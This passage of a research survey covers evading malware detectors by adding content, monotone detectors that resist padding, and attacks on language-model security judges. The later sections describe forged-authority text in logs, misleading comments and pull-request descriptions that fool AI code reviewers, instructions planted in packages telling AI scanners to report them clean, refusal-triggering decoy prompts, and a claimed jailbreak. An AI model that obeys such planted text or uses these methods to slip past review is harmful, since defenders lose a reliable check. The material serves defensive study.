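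One might expect a neural network to cope better than a simple sum of weights. But Herzog and colleagues show that networks which take Drebin's list of ones and zeros as input begin with a sum as well. Each feature s has a list of learned weights, w(s), and the first layer computes

r = the sum of w(s) over all features s present in the app

The later layers receive only this total, so benign features can cancel malicious ones, as in the spam filters, before those layers can compare them. Many small pieces of benign evidence can also add up and outweigh the malicious evidence, even if none of it cancels.

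The researchers observed both effects in DeepDrebin, a neural network from 2017. In its first layer of internal units, some units tend to raise the malware score when active and others tend to lower it. Under the full-knowledge attack, the share of score-raising units active in a typical app fell from 28% to 13%, while the share of score-lowering units rose from 18% to 29%. All 109 malicious apps that the network had caught in that sample then evaded detection.

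Detectors made of decision trees do not add up features in this way, but they did no better. The full-knowledge attacker completely evaded all three unprotected ones. The main exception was RAMDA, a 2021 neural detector designed to resist such attacks. Of the malware RAMDA caught before it was disguised, the blind attacker got 12% past it and the full-knowledge attacker got 64%. RAMDA also flags apps whose features fit poorly with the patterns it has learned, which may explain why adding unrelated code was less effective.

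### What monthly relearning recovered

In the results so far, the detectors were updated every month but never learned from disguised malware. Lowd and Meek had found that retraining on padded spam restored their filters, but their spammers did not look for new words afterwards. In a harder test, Herzog and colleagues let both the detector and the attacker adapt each month. From January 2022, the attacker, who had full knowledge of the current detector, disguised every malicious app, and the disguised apps replaced the originals in the pool from which the detector learned.

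The table gives the results for eight of the 13 detectors. TIF is a neural detector trained to stay accurate as apps change, LightGBM uses decision trees, and DRMD uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Herzog and colleagues built the two DeepSets models. The first uses a fixed list of 10,000 features, as the other detectors do, and the second can take in features it has never seen.

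| Detector | Evasion, no disguised apps in training | Evasion, monthly relearning on disguised apps | F1 without attack | F1 under attack, with relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 0.305 | 0.000 |
| TIF | 100% | 97% | 0.396 | 0.019 |
| LightGBM | 100% | 81% | 0.381 | 0.091 |
| DeepDrebin | 100% | 55% | 0.375 | 0.174 |
| RAMDA | 64% | 36% | 0.363 | 0.252 |
| DRMD | 100% | 26% | 0.436 | 0.323 |
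| DeepSets, any features | 97% | 25% | 0.481 | 0.367 |
| DeepSets, fixed list | 97% | 20% | 0.429 | 0.337 |

Retraining helped some detectors a lot and others hardly at all. DRMD caught none of the disguised malware before retraining, and afterward caught about three-quarters of what it would have caught without the disguise. Drebin gained nothing. Retraining gives it new weights, but an attacker who knows them can choose different code to add. Newer designs were not reliably better. TIF, which dates from 2026, still lost nearly all its detections.

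No detector in the table recovered fully. Even the two DeepSets models and DRMD missed between a fifth and a quarter of the malware they would otherwise have caught, and their F1 scores fell by around 0.1. That is far better than without relearning, but well short of the near-complete recovery in the spam experiment.

Herzog and colleagues also tested a more cautious attacker. The analysts mostly label apps that the detector is uncertain about, so an attacker can avoid their attention by adding code until the detector is confident that the app is benign. This helped against some detectors, including HCC, another neural detector, where evasion rose from 83% to 91%. But evasion of DRMD fell from 26% to 21%.

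The relearning results depend on correct labels. The detectors received the true label for every app selected for examination, however well the attacker had disguised it. Analysts at a real company would have to recognise the malware before they could label it, and an attack that satisfied the plausibility constraint would make that harder.

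## Detectors whose score cannot be lowered by adding content

Relearning can start only after someone recognises the disguised malware, and by then the attacker can switch to different padding. Some researchers have instead built detectors whose score never falls when a file gains content, so padding doesn't help even an attacker who knows every weight.

Researchers call these detectors monotone. Herzog and colleagues write the condition as

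f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) for every finite set of features o

Here S is the set of features in the original file, o is whatever the attacker adds, and f is the score. If the detector flags every file that scores at least τ, and it flags the original, then f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) ≥ τ, so it flags the padded file too.

Monotonicity protects only the detections that the detector would have made without the added content. A detector that flags nothing is also monotone, so the property is useful only if the detector remains accurate enough.

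The guarantee also fails if added content can remove or reduce a feature. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, give the example of a detector that records each character's share of a file's readable text. Adding text made of other characters lowers the shares of the original ones. A length limit, like the one in Tang and Li's spam filters, causes a similar problem because padding at the start can push the payload past the cutoff.

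### Removing the negative weights

Good word attacks on spam filters worked because some words had negative weights. The simplest monotone detector has none. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe one that flags a file when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ |b|

where xᵢ again records whether feature i is present, every weight wᵢ is zero or more, and |b| acts as the threshold. During training, the software resets any negative weight to zero after each update. Features typical of legitimate files end up with weights near zero. They still influence where training sets the threshold, but they have no effect on the score of a new file.

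Constraining only the last layer of a neural network leaves it open to evasion. When Herzog and colleagues constrained DeepDrebin this way, its F1 score fell from 0.375 to 0.175, and the full-knowledge attacker still got all the detected malware past it. The earlier layers could still cancel malicious evidence before it reached the last one. Constraining every layer stopped the attacks completely but lowered F1 to 0.131.

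Fleshman and colleagues applied the constraint to MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows programs. An attacker with full knowledge, who could add unlimited bytes in an unused section of the file, evaded the original 95.4% of the time and the constrained version 0.6% of the time. The second rate should have been zero, and *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites later studies that got malware past the constrained MalConv by appending content. The constraint fails because of the network's first step, a lookup table that turns each byte into eight numbers. Appended bytes replace a filler value, and their numbers can be lower than the filler's, so adding bytes can reduce the network's input.

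Decision trees can also be monotone. A tree checks a file's features one at a time and ends with a score, and a boosted model adds up the scores of many trees. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, used software that limits the scores at each check so that having a feature never leads to a lower score than lacking it. If no tree's score can fall when a file gains features, the total cannot fall either.

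### Keeping the strongest evidence instead of the total

Most neural detectors for Android apps begin by adding up the numbers that represent each feature (sum pooling). MalSets, a detector by Herzog and colleagues, instead keeps only the largest number in each position (max pooling).

Suppose a detector describes each feature with two numbers, one for suspicious behaviour and one for ordinary behaviour. An app has one malicious feature, (3, 0), and the attacker adds four harmless features, each (−0.5, 1). Sum pooling gives (1, 4), because the added features cancel two-thirds of the suspicious value. Max pooling gives (3, 1), because none of the added features has a suspicious value above 3.

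The detector's final step, called the head, then turns the two numbers into a score. An ordinary head might subtract the second number from the first. A monotone head can't subtract, but it might add a fifth of the second number to the first. The results below use a threshold of 2.5.

| Pooling | Head | Score before | Score after | Still flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Ordinary | 3 | −3 | No |
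| Sum | Monotone | 3 | 1.8 | No |
| Max | Ordinary | 3 | 2 | No |
| Max | Monotone | 3 | 3.2 | Yes |

Max pooling alone fails because the harmless features still raise the second number, and an ordinary head lowers the app's score when that number rises. A monotone head alone fails because sum pooling cancels the evidence before it reaches the head.

MalSets combines the two in four steps:

1. A general-purpose text encoder turns the name of each feature, such as a permission or a web address, into 3,072 numbers.
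2. A small neural network reduces these to 200 numbers, handling each feature separately.
3. Max pooling keeps the highest value in each of the 200 positions.
4. A monotone head multiplies these values by weights that are never negative and adds them up.

The first two steps can use negative weights, and only the head needs a constraint, because the numbers for one feature don't depend on what else the app contains. The text encoder also lets MalSets process features that weren't in its training data, which most Android detectors ignore.

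Because the small network never outputs negative numbers, a version of MalSets that used sum pooling instead of max pooling was also monotone and equally hard to evade. But its F1 score was lower (0.363 versus 0.384), probably because many weak signals could add up to as much as one strong one.

### What the guarantee costs

None of the benchmark's five attackers got any malware past MalSets that it would otherwise have caught, and the same was true of the other fully monotone detectors. The table compares each of these detectors, when not under attack, with the ordinary detector it was based on.

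| Design | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin (sum of weights) | 0.305 | 0.236 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.381 | 0.239 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.375 | 0.131 |
| DeepSets, fixed list of features | 0.429 | 0.350 |
| DeepSets, any features (monotone version: MalSets) | 0.481 | 0.384 |

MalSets lost a fifth of its F1 score, while DeepDrebin lost almost two-thirds. Some loss is inevitable. If a benign app has every feature of a malicious one, plus others, a monotone detector must score the benign app at least as high, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the benign app. Herzog and colleagues found that this problem affected 32% of malware when the detector used the usual list of 10,000 features. When it could use every feature, the problem affected only 3%, because the additional features usually included something that the benign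 apps lacked.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what else the defender can do. Without relearning on disguised apps, the full-knowledge attacker reduced the F1 score of the unprotected DeepSets model from 0.481 to 0.023. With monthly relearning, DeepSets recovered to 0.367, slightly below MalSets, and it was much more accurate than MalSets when nobody attacked. But the recovery depended on correct labels, and DeepSets reached only 0.303 against the more cautious attacker. MalSets stayed at 0.384 throughout. A monotone detector may therefore help a company a lot if it cannot identify disguised malware quickly, and little otherwise.

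Incer and colleagues tested a monotone detector on a larger collection, 1.1 million Windows programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. With about 1% of benign programs wrongly flagged, it caught 61.9% of malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector. The gap averaged about 13 percentage points over five test dates and ranged from 8 to 20. It is not due to monotonicity alone, because the researchers also removed features that attackers could easily change in either direction, such as the network addresses a program contacts.

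These detectors can also wrongly flag more of honest users' files. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, found that monotone decision trees wrongly flagged 1.8% to 1.9% of benign PDFs, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary neural network.

In one setting, monotonicity was an advantage even without an attacker. In *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, mostly at the security company Kaspersky, studied detectors that watch a program as it runs. The detector receives a log that grows line by line, and it has to stop the program as soon as the program looks malicious. An ordinary detector may change its verdict several times as the log grows, but a monotone detector's score never falls, so its verdict changes at most once.

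They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious program scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On complete logs, the ordinary detector had an AUC of 0.999998, and three monotone versions had AUCs between 0.987 and 0.994. When each program was judged by its highest score at any point in its log, the monotone versions did just as well, but the ordinary detector fell to 0.51. It had learned to rely on signs of harmless activity, which might not appear until later in the log. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary detector, which was trained only on complete logs. But there was no obvious way to train it on partial ones, because a malicious program may do nothing wrong for a long time, and it is unclear how to label its early log.

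### Using a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one

A company can use both detectors together. Incer and colleagues also tried flagging a program if either the monotone or the ordinary detector flagged it, with each set more strictly to keep false positives at about 1% overall. The pair caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% of all malware, and an attacker could not reduce that share by adding features. The ordinary detector caught the other 17%, which an attacker could still get past it.

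Microsoft uses a similar arrangement in its Defender antivirus software. It introduced its first monotone model in late 2018, after reading Incer and colleagues' paper, and later ran three of them alongside its ordinary models. Microsoft says the monotone models catch less malware overall, but that each month one of them protects an average of 200,000 devices from malware that the other models miss. It also says the monotone models are key to stopping attacks like the one on Cylance's product.

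### Whether a robust detector has to be monotone

Given these costs, one might look for a detector that resists additions in some other way. Gimenez and colleagues prove that, in a certain sense, there is none. They call a detector robust if no change available to the attacker can turn a flagged program into one that passes:

if f(P) ≥ τ, then f(P′) ≥ τ for every program P′ that the attacker can make from P

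The first result is that monotonicity is sufficient for robustness. If the attacker's changes can only increase the features, and the detector's score can only rise as the features increase, then the detector is robust. The second result is that monotonicity is also necessary, if the features can be redefined. Any robust detector is equivalent to a step that converts the features into new ones, followed by a monotone detector. The proof orders programs by how suspicious the detector rates them and uses that order to define the new features. This doesn't help anyone build a robust detector, since it starts from one that already exists.

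Strictly speaking, the definition requires the detector's decision to flag a program to be monotone, not its score. If the threshold is 0.5, a detector remains robust even when padding lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.8.

Gimenez and colleagues then designed ERDALT, a system that learns a suitable description from examples of attacks. If an attacker replaces one Windows function with another that does the same job, the count of the first falls and the count of the second rises, which could fool a monotone detector that uses the two counts separately. The sum of the counts doesn't change. ERDALT looks for combinations like this sum, which the example attacks never reduce, and passes them to a monotone neural network.

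The researchers ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs that each detector had caught. The last column shows how many of them the detector still caught whichever attack was used.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Never disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Standard set | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | Standard set | 0.927 | 73.5% |
| Boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 0.923 | 99.0% |
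| Monotone boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 0.762 | 100% |
| ERDALT | Learned combinations | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| Random forest | Standard features that the example attacks never lowered | 0.952 | 100% |

The choice of features mattered more than the type of detector. A monotone detector with the standard features was no safer than an ordinary one, because the attacks could lower some of those features. ERDALT did well on both measures, but discarding the vulnerable features and training an ordinary random forest did better. Neither method is guaranteed to resist attacks that were missing from the examples. Each attack also had only 60 seconds per program.

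### Why a monotone classifier cannot excuse honest users

The attacker in the running example attaches source code, build files and documentation so that the classifier will pass a request it would otherwise flag. The honest developer also needs the classifier to pass such a request because of these files.

A classifier is immune to additions if every request it flags stays flagged, whatever the sender adds. It is lenient toward attached files if attaching them makes some flagged request pass. No classifier can be both, because the two definitions contradict each other. A larger model or better training data would not change this.

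In the running example, a monotone classifier that flags the request without the files must also flag it with them. It therefore does no better than a classifier that ignores the files. It stops all 200 attackers but also turns away all 999 honest users.

The researchers who built monotone malware detectors accepted this drawback fairly readily, since they could measure it as a modest loss of accuracy. It may be harder to accept for dual-use requests, where legitimate users and attackers often send the same payload and differ mostly in the context they give. Jorgensen and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when their spam filter ignored every word typical of legitimate email and caught much less spam as a result.

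A classifier could still let the files lower a score without letting them change the decision. The same requests would be refused, but the score could help a company decide which flagged requests a person should review first.

### Context that can safely lower the score

Gimenez and colleagues define robustness only against changes the attacker can make, so evidence that the attacker cannot add or alter can lower the score without breaking the guarantee. This leaves three ways to lower the scores of honest users.

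One approach is to verify the context. Incer and colleagues did this with digital signatures, which show who published a program. They gave each trusted publisher a feature that equals 1 if that publisher has not signed the program and 0 if it has. Adding a trusted publisher's signature would lower the score, but an attacker can't forge one. Removing a signature is easy but raises the score. A trusted publisher had to have signed at least 100 benign programs in the training data and no malicious ones, and the researchers then checked that it was well known.

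Microsoft's monotone models, by contrast, ignore signatures. The company describes attackers who impersonated registered businesses to trick certificate issuers into giving them signing certificates. LockerGoga, a type of ransomware that appeared in early 2019, carried a valid signature from a trusted issuer. Incer and colleagues' short list would exclude a fraudster's newly invented business, but it wouldn't help if somebody stole a trusted publisher's signing key. Verification depends on the reliability of the outside source, and whether attackers can obtain the evidence may change over time.

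Another way is to count context that attackers can produce only at considerable expense, which rules out source code that anyone can download in a minute. Incer and colleagues used a reputation score from the security company Symantec, based on how many people's computers had run a program. An attacker could in principle earn a good reputation, but would first have to get the program onto many machines. The researchers said they aimed to make evasion unprofitable for most attackers, not impossible.

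The third is to cap how far self-supplied context can lower the score. If the cap is c, then

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S) − c

Any request that would score at least τ + c on its own stays flagged, whatever the sender attaches. A request that would score between τ and τ + c can pass with the right attachments, whether it comes from an attacker or an honest user. A cap therefore makes most sense when requests in that range could do only limited harm.

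### Attacks that do more than add

Monotone detectors do not protect against an attacker who removes or alters suspicious content. Chen and colleagues showed how large this weakness can be for PDFs. A PDF's contents form a tree, with up to 42 branches directly under the root in their data. They calculated the share of malicious PDFs that a detector was certain to catch after any changes of a given kind. The last column shows results for a neural network they trained to withstand small additions and deletions.

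| Changes | Ordinary neural network | Monotone trees | Trained on small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additions in one branch | 0% | 99% | 92% |
| Additions anywhere | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| Deletions in one branch | 90% | 9% | 99.7% |
| Deletions in two branches | 50% | 0% | 85% |

The monotone detector was excellent against additions but very poor when attackers deleted content. These figures exaggerate the danger somewhat, because many of the deletions would stop the malware from working. One attack on the monotone detectors disguised every file successfully, but none of the resulting PDFs was still malicious because the attack had deleted the harmful code. The researchers then wrote an attack that moved the harmful code elsewhere in the file and deleted other material. It eventually evaded the monotone detector every time by changing no more than 10 features.

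Attackers can also move the harmful code from its original file into a benign one. A monotone detector will flag the new file if it would flag the harmful code by itself. But if its score for the original file depended partly on other features of that file, it may miss the new one, which lacks them. When Chen and colleagues moved the code from 250 malicious PDFs into benign ones, a monotone detector caught 48.8% of the resulting files and an ordinary neural network caught none.

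Attackers can also disguise the payload. Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program so that its contents are unreadable until it runs. Fleshman and colleagues left packing out of their tests and suggested watching the program run instead. Incer and colleagues treated the use of any packer as a suspicious feature, which helps only if legitimate programs seldom use packers. Disguising a request to an AI model is easier than disguising malware, because rewording a request doesn't risk breaking it.

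All these guarantees also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data. An attacker who can influence that data might put the features of their malware into benign programs, so that the detector no longer treats those features as suspicious. Incer and colleagues excluded this kind of attack, known as poisoning, and Herzog and colleagues say that it could work against MalSets. A monotone detector may also be easier to abuse to get harmless files flagged. Anyone who can insert suspicious content into somebody else's file can get it flagged, and nothing the owner adds will clear it. Fleshman and colleagues reasonably assume that few people would want their own software flagged, but a competitor might want to do this to them.

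Giving a language model this property is harder still, because a word can change the meaning of the words around it. *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models* (2026) describes a model with no negative weights in some of its layers. This constraint made the model much less vulnerable to one kind of automated attack and its summaries of documents only slightly worse. But it did not apply to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of a text, so added text can still affect how the model interprets a harmful request. The paper leaves theoretical guarantees to future work.

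## Language models that judge text containing false assurances

A company can use a language model as a misuse classifier by giving it a policy and asking whether a request or file breaks that policy. Unlike the spam filters above, which give each word a fixed weight, a language model can count a word for or against a request depending on the sentence around it, so adding a list of harmless words should work less well against it.

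An attacker can falsely claim in a text that an administrator has approved a file, or that a dangerous request is for staff training, and the language model judging the text may accept the claim. The model receives its own instructions and the material it is judging as one stream of text, so an attacker can also try prompt injection, which means adding instructions to that material.

### Context that the defender collects

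Context can help a language model a great deal. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIELD, a system that looks for intrusions in the activity logs of an organisation's computers. It picks out the most suspicious events and gives them to a language model, along with connected events and a profile of normal activity. The profile lists how often each command ran during a period without attacks.

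On each of three datasets from DARPA, the US military's research agency, SHIELD raised between zero and three false alarms, while two rival detectors raised between 17,000 and 80,000. But in one dataset SHIELD found only 15 of 47 malicious processes, files and addresses, while the rivals found 43 and 46.

The profile's contribution is less clear. Sun and colleagues credit it with preventing a surge of false positives, but their detailed results suggest that it instead helped SHIELD catch more malicious items. On the dataset where the profile mattered most, SHIELD missed 119 of 123 malicious items without it and 55 with it. The reported precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) without the profile implies only about one false alarm. On two other datasets, removing the profile changed little. False alarms rose far more when the researchers skipped the final step, in which the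 model weighs suspicious events against their surroundings. Precision then fell from 96% to 3% on the first dataset.

In *ContextBuddy* (2025), an assistant that suggested relevant context reduced the false positives of simulated security analysts by 35% to 80% on one dataset.

SHIELD's profile is hard to fake because the defender collects it before any attack. Sun and colleagues inserted as many as 4,000 fake events into the log so that malicious activity would resemble normal activity. SHIELD then found 14 malicious items instead of 15 and raised three false alarms instead of none. But the fake events only imitated ordinary behaviour, and the test did not include written claims meant to persuade the model.

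### Defensive wording as a sign of safety

Other systems rely on context that the user writes. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a language model that screens messages to public service chatbots in Singapore. Its instructions are to ignore fictional, academic and historical framing and look at the underlying request. If the user wants detailed harmful methods, the model looks for "safety indicators", such as the words "identify", "detect" and "mitigate", and treats the request as legitimate if it finds them and as an attack if it doesn't. For example, it should block a request to explain how phishing works but allow a request to explain how to identify phishing emails.

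Le and colleagues tested the judge on 770 legitimate messages and 159 attacks. The version in use, built on a small Google model, caught 87% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 30 of the legitimate messages. A version built on GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged fewer legitimate messages but caught only 79% of the attacks.

The researchers have published the safety indicators, which look much like a new list of good words. The instructions warn the judge not to rely on a bare claim that a request is "for prevention", but the list includes the word "prevent".

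A spammer can add words typical of legitimate email without changing the sales pitch, but an attacker who adds defensive wording to a request may change what they are asking for. Someone who asks how to recognise phishing emails will probably get advice on recognising them, which is less useful to a phisher than a finished email. This protection does not apply to dual-use requests, where attackers and defenders need the same answer, such as a list of a program's security flaws.

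Le and colleagues' attacks included fictional and academic cover stories, but their results combine all types of attack, so they do not show how often an attacker could succeed by faking a defensive purpose.

In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) explain that graders at Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, score a request on what it asks for, even if the user claims to be a penetration tester. They do this before reading the model's answer, because a harmless answer can make the request look innocent. They then score how much closer the answer brings the user to causing harm. A stated purpose still has some influence. Providing a working scanner counts as a medium-severity failure if the request concerned the user's own code, but as a critical one if it mentioned a specific target. Refusing a legitimate request also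 counts as a failure.

In September 2026, Scale AI tested six models on 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The worst, whose weights anyone can download, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of them. The leading closed models all stayed under 16%, and the best two under 1%. These rates combine all 20 tactics used in the prompts, so they don't isolate the effect of cover stories. Each prompt was also a single message, but a real attacker can try again after a refusal.

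### Forged authority in security logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested false claims more directly. Security teams use language models to sort through logs, but attackers write some of the text in those logs. A web server, for example, records the address a visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request, and the visitor can put almost any text in either.

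The researchers generated 200 artificial log entries for each of three tasks, 120 of which recorded attacks. They added a short text to one field of each malicious entry and gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They tested four kinds of text against four levels of defence on each task, for a total of 48 conditions. The table shows how often the model labelled malicious entries benign.

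| Added text | No defence | Labelled fields | Labelled fields and keyword filter | Labelled fields and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Imitation of the log's own format or an analyst's notes | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Command made to look like encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

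The model mislabelled none of the entries that carried a blunt command, but it often mislabelled entries containing a false statement that someone in charge had cleared them. Ordinary mistakes probably explain little of this 68% error rate, since the model made none on the entries with commands.

The most effective defence against forged authority was to mark where each field began and ended and tell the model that the contents were untrusted. Adding a filter for suspicious phrases did not help, though the difference between 15% and 22% could be due to chance. Restricting the model to a fixed set of answers seems to have made things worse. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with fewer possible answers gives more weight to the forged authority, but they did not test this explanation. A fixed set of answers also cannot stop the model from reading the forged claim before it answers.

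The model was easier to mislead when it had to summarise an entry. Imitating the log's format succeeded 96% of the time without defences and 38% with fixed answers. Even blunt commands worked in up to 15% of cases. The summaries usually left the attack out or played it down rather than calling it benign, so a check that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. In the third task, recommending a response, forged authority led the model to advise against acting on 34% of attacks without defences and 11% to 21% with them.

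These rates may not apply to other models. gpt-4o-mini was already old and small by the standards of 2026, and such results date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a program that used earlier studies to predict the model's errors. It predicted that blunt commands would work 92% of the time in the labelling task without defences, but the actual rate was zero. Newer models may likewise have learned to distrust forged authority. On the other hand, the attackers in this experiment could not see the model's answers and improve their text, as many real attackers could.

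### Misleading comments in code review

Code review offers better evidence on recent models. Many software projects use language models to check proposed changes for security flaws. A contributor who plants a flaw can claim in a code comment or in the description of the change that the code is safe. Neither affects how the program runs, so the flaw still works.

*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) tested misleading comments on four detectors built on small or older models, including GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini, using 125 programs with a common memory error. A fixed comment stating that the code was safe changed the verdict on only 3% to 17% of the errors a detector had caught. But when another model wrote the comments and revised them in response to the detector's explanations, at least one comment succeeded for 91% to 100% of the errors. The most effective comments contained what looked like a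 careful security analysis, or appealed to evidence the detector could not check from the code.

Telling the four detectors to distrust comments reduced the attack's success on one from 96% to 42% but barely helped the other three. Some detectors repeated the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the comment anyway. Having each detector analyse the code without comments first, then showing it that analysis, worked better. This stopped every attack on one detector and halved the success rate on two, but it hardly helped the fourth, in which several copies of a model debate each other. The copy assigned to defend the code used the false comment as an argument.

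The best defence was a separate model that removed any comment it could not verify against the code. With this filter in place, fewer than 3% of attacks succeeded. However, Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested it only on comments written to fool the detectors, and did not let the attacker adapt to the filter.

Results for stronger models conflict. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, cite a study by Thornton, with only 100 samples, in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models. They also cite Alexopoulos and colleagues, who got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past working review systems by repeatedly refining the text that accompanied the code.

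In *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. They used 159 real vulnerabilities and gave each attacker up to five attempts. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and a working exploit confirmed that it was still vulnerable.

| What the attacker could change | Success against Sonnet 5 | Success against GPT-5.5 |
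|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Description, in five prepared versions | 4.4% | 1.3% |
| Description, revised after each rejection | 8.2% | 1.3% |
| The code itself | 20.8% | 15.7% |
| Code, description and replies to the reviewer | 44.0% | Not tested |

The comment attack adapted Wu and Nita-Rotaru's method, so newer reviewers seem much harder to fool with comments alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker could test up to 60 comments per program, and Gong and colleagues' reviewers could run the code instead of only reading it. But the older detectors did far worse even within the first ten comments, which were enough to hide 43% to 100% of the errors.

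The last row, where attackers could change the code, is less reassuring. They fixed the problem that the reviewer had reported but left a related one in place. Adding either a new description or replies made little difference, but adding both more than doubled the success rate. In one case, the attacker fixed part of a flaw and claimed that the fix covered the rest, and the reviewer accepted this without tracing the code. An assurance may be more convincing when part of it is true.

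Honest contributors need the reviewer to explain its rejections so they can fix mistakes, but these explanations also helped attackers. When attackers could change only the code, their success rate against Sonnet 5 was 12% if they learned only that it had rejected the change, and 21% if they also saw where the problem was and why.

Gong and colleagues repeated the 33 code-only attacks that had beaten Sonnet 5, again allowing the attacker five attempts. A stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, stopped 18 of them. Sonnet 5 stopped 23 when told to check whether the underlying cause was gone, and 29 when given a working exploit to run against the code. None of these reviewers rejected any of the 33 genuine fixes. Such checks rely on how the code behaves, which a contributor cannot change by describing the code differently.

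### Why assurances are more dangerous than alarms

Liu and Gao found that models scrutinise reassuring claims less than alarming ones. They gave 11 model configurations code samples, some with a security flaw and some with the flaw repaired, along with notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others falsely stated that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

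Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than false assurances. This is probably because an alarm about a missing check prompts the model to look for the check, which it then finds, while an assurance that the check exists makes it less likely to look.

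True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be due to chance, while false notes lowered it a lot. However, the notes appeared to come from a tool, so the models may have relied on them more than they would on an attacker's comment.

This is a problem for a misuse classifier that uses context to avoid flagging honest users, because the context that lowers the score is what most needs checking, and a language model may be least likely to check it. Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. The most promising instruction failed when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new examples. It worked better to have the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then show it which notes had failed. When the assurances were false, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, and it did not harm that model's performance on true notes. A second model gained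 about half as much, but that gain was not statistically significant.

### Text meant to make the analyst refuse

Attackers have also tried the opposite approach, adding text that looks more dangerous than the payload. The security company ESET found that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, had put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment inside a malicious script (Markovic, *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, August 2026). The comment did not affect what the script did. According to ESET, the aim was to make an AI system refuse to continue before it reached the harmful code.

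WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* (ESET, September 2026) adds that the group had used the script against a target in Ukraine. It also describes malicious software packages containing text that instructs AI scanners to report them as clean. Both accounts present the nuclear request as an attempt, and neither gives a success rate.

The trick works if the security system treats the model's refusal as a missing result and lets the file through. If the system instead treats a refusal as a warning and sends the file for further checks, the comment draws attention to the malware, so attackers would have no reason to add it. The checks would create some extra work, because harmless files can also contain alarming text.

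Padding can also keep a model from examining the payload properly. WeLiveSecurity describes a package that repeated a harmless phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can process at once. Shorter padding may be enough to distract a model. Sun and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o's accuracy at finding relevant information fell from 98% to 70% as the text grew from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens (word fragments).

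*SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system with the same name, which blocks prompts designed to waste computing power. In an illustrative example, a short harmful fragment inside a long, mostly harmless prompt gets past all three of the system's checks, one of which is a language model. The system then finds the fragment by testing parts of the prompt separately, much as Jorgensen and colleagues judged parts of an email. It can block that fragment in later prompts, but only after the first attack has succeeded.

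## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers

Anthropic had to decide how far to trust unverified context when it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public on June 9, 2026. The model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company expected criminals to try hard to use it for that. Anthropic also released the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend important software.

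Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model that answers the user. They examine both the user's request and the model's output. When they detect a cybersecurity task they should block, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and tells the user. Anthropic considers this fallback far better for the user than a refusal. Other classifiers cover biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

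Because the classifiers are separate from the main model, persuading the model to cooperate does not switch them off. Anthropic relied on this point shortly after the launch, when a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the hacker had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, and that some of the published answers did not come from Fable 5. But an attacker can still mislead the classifiers with a request that looks harmless.

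### Four categories of request

Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, which it published after the events of June described below.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from antivirus software, stealing data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block for now |
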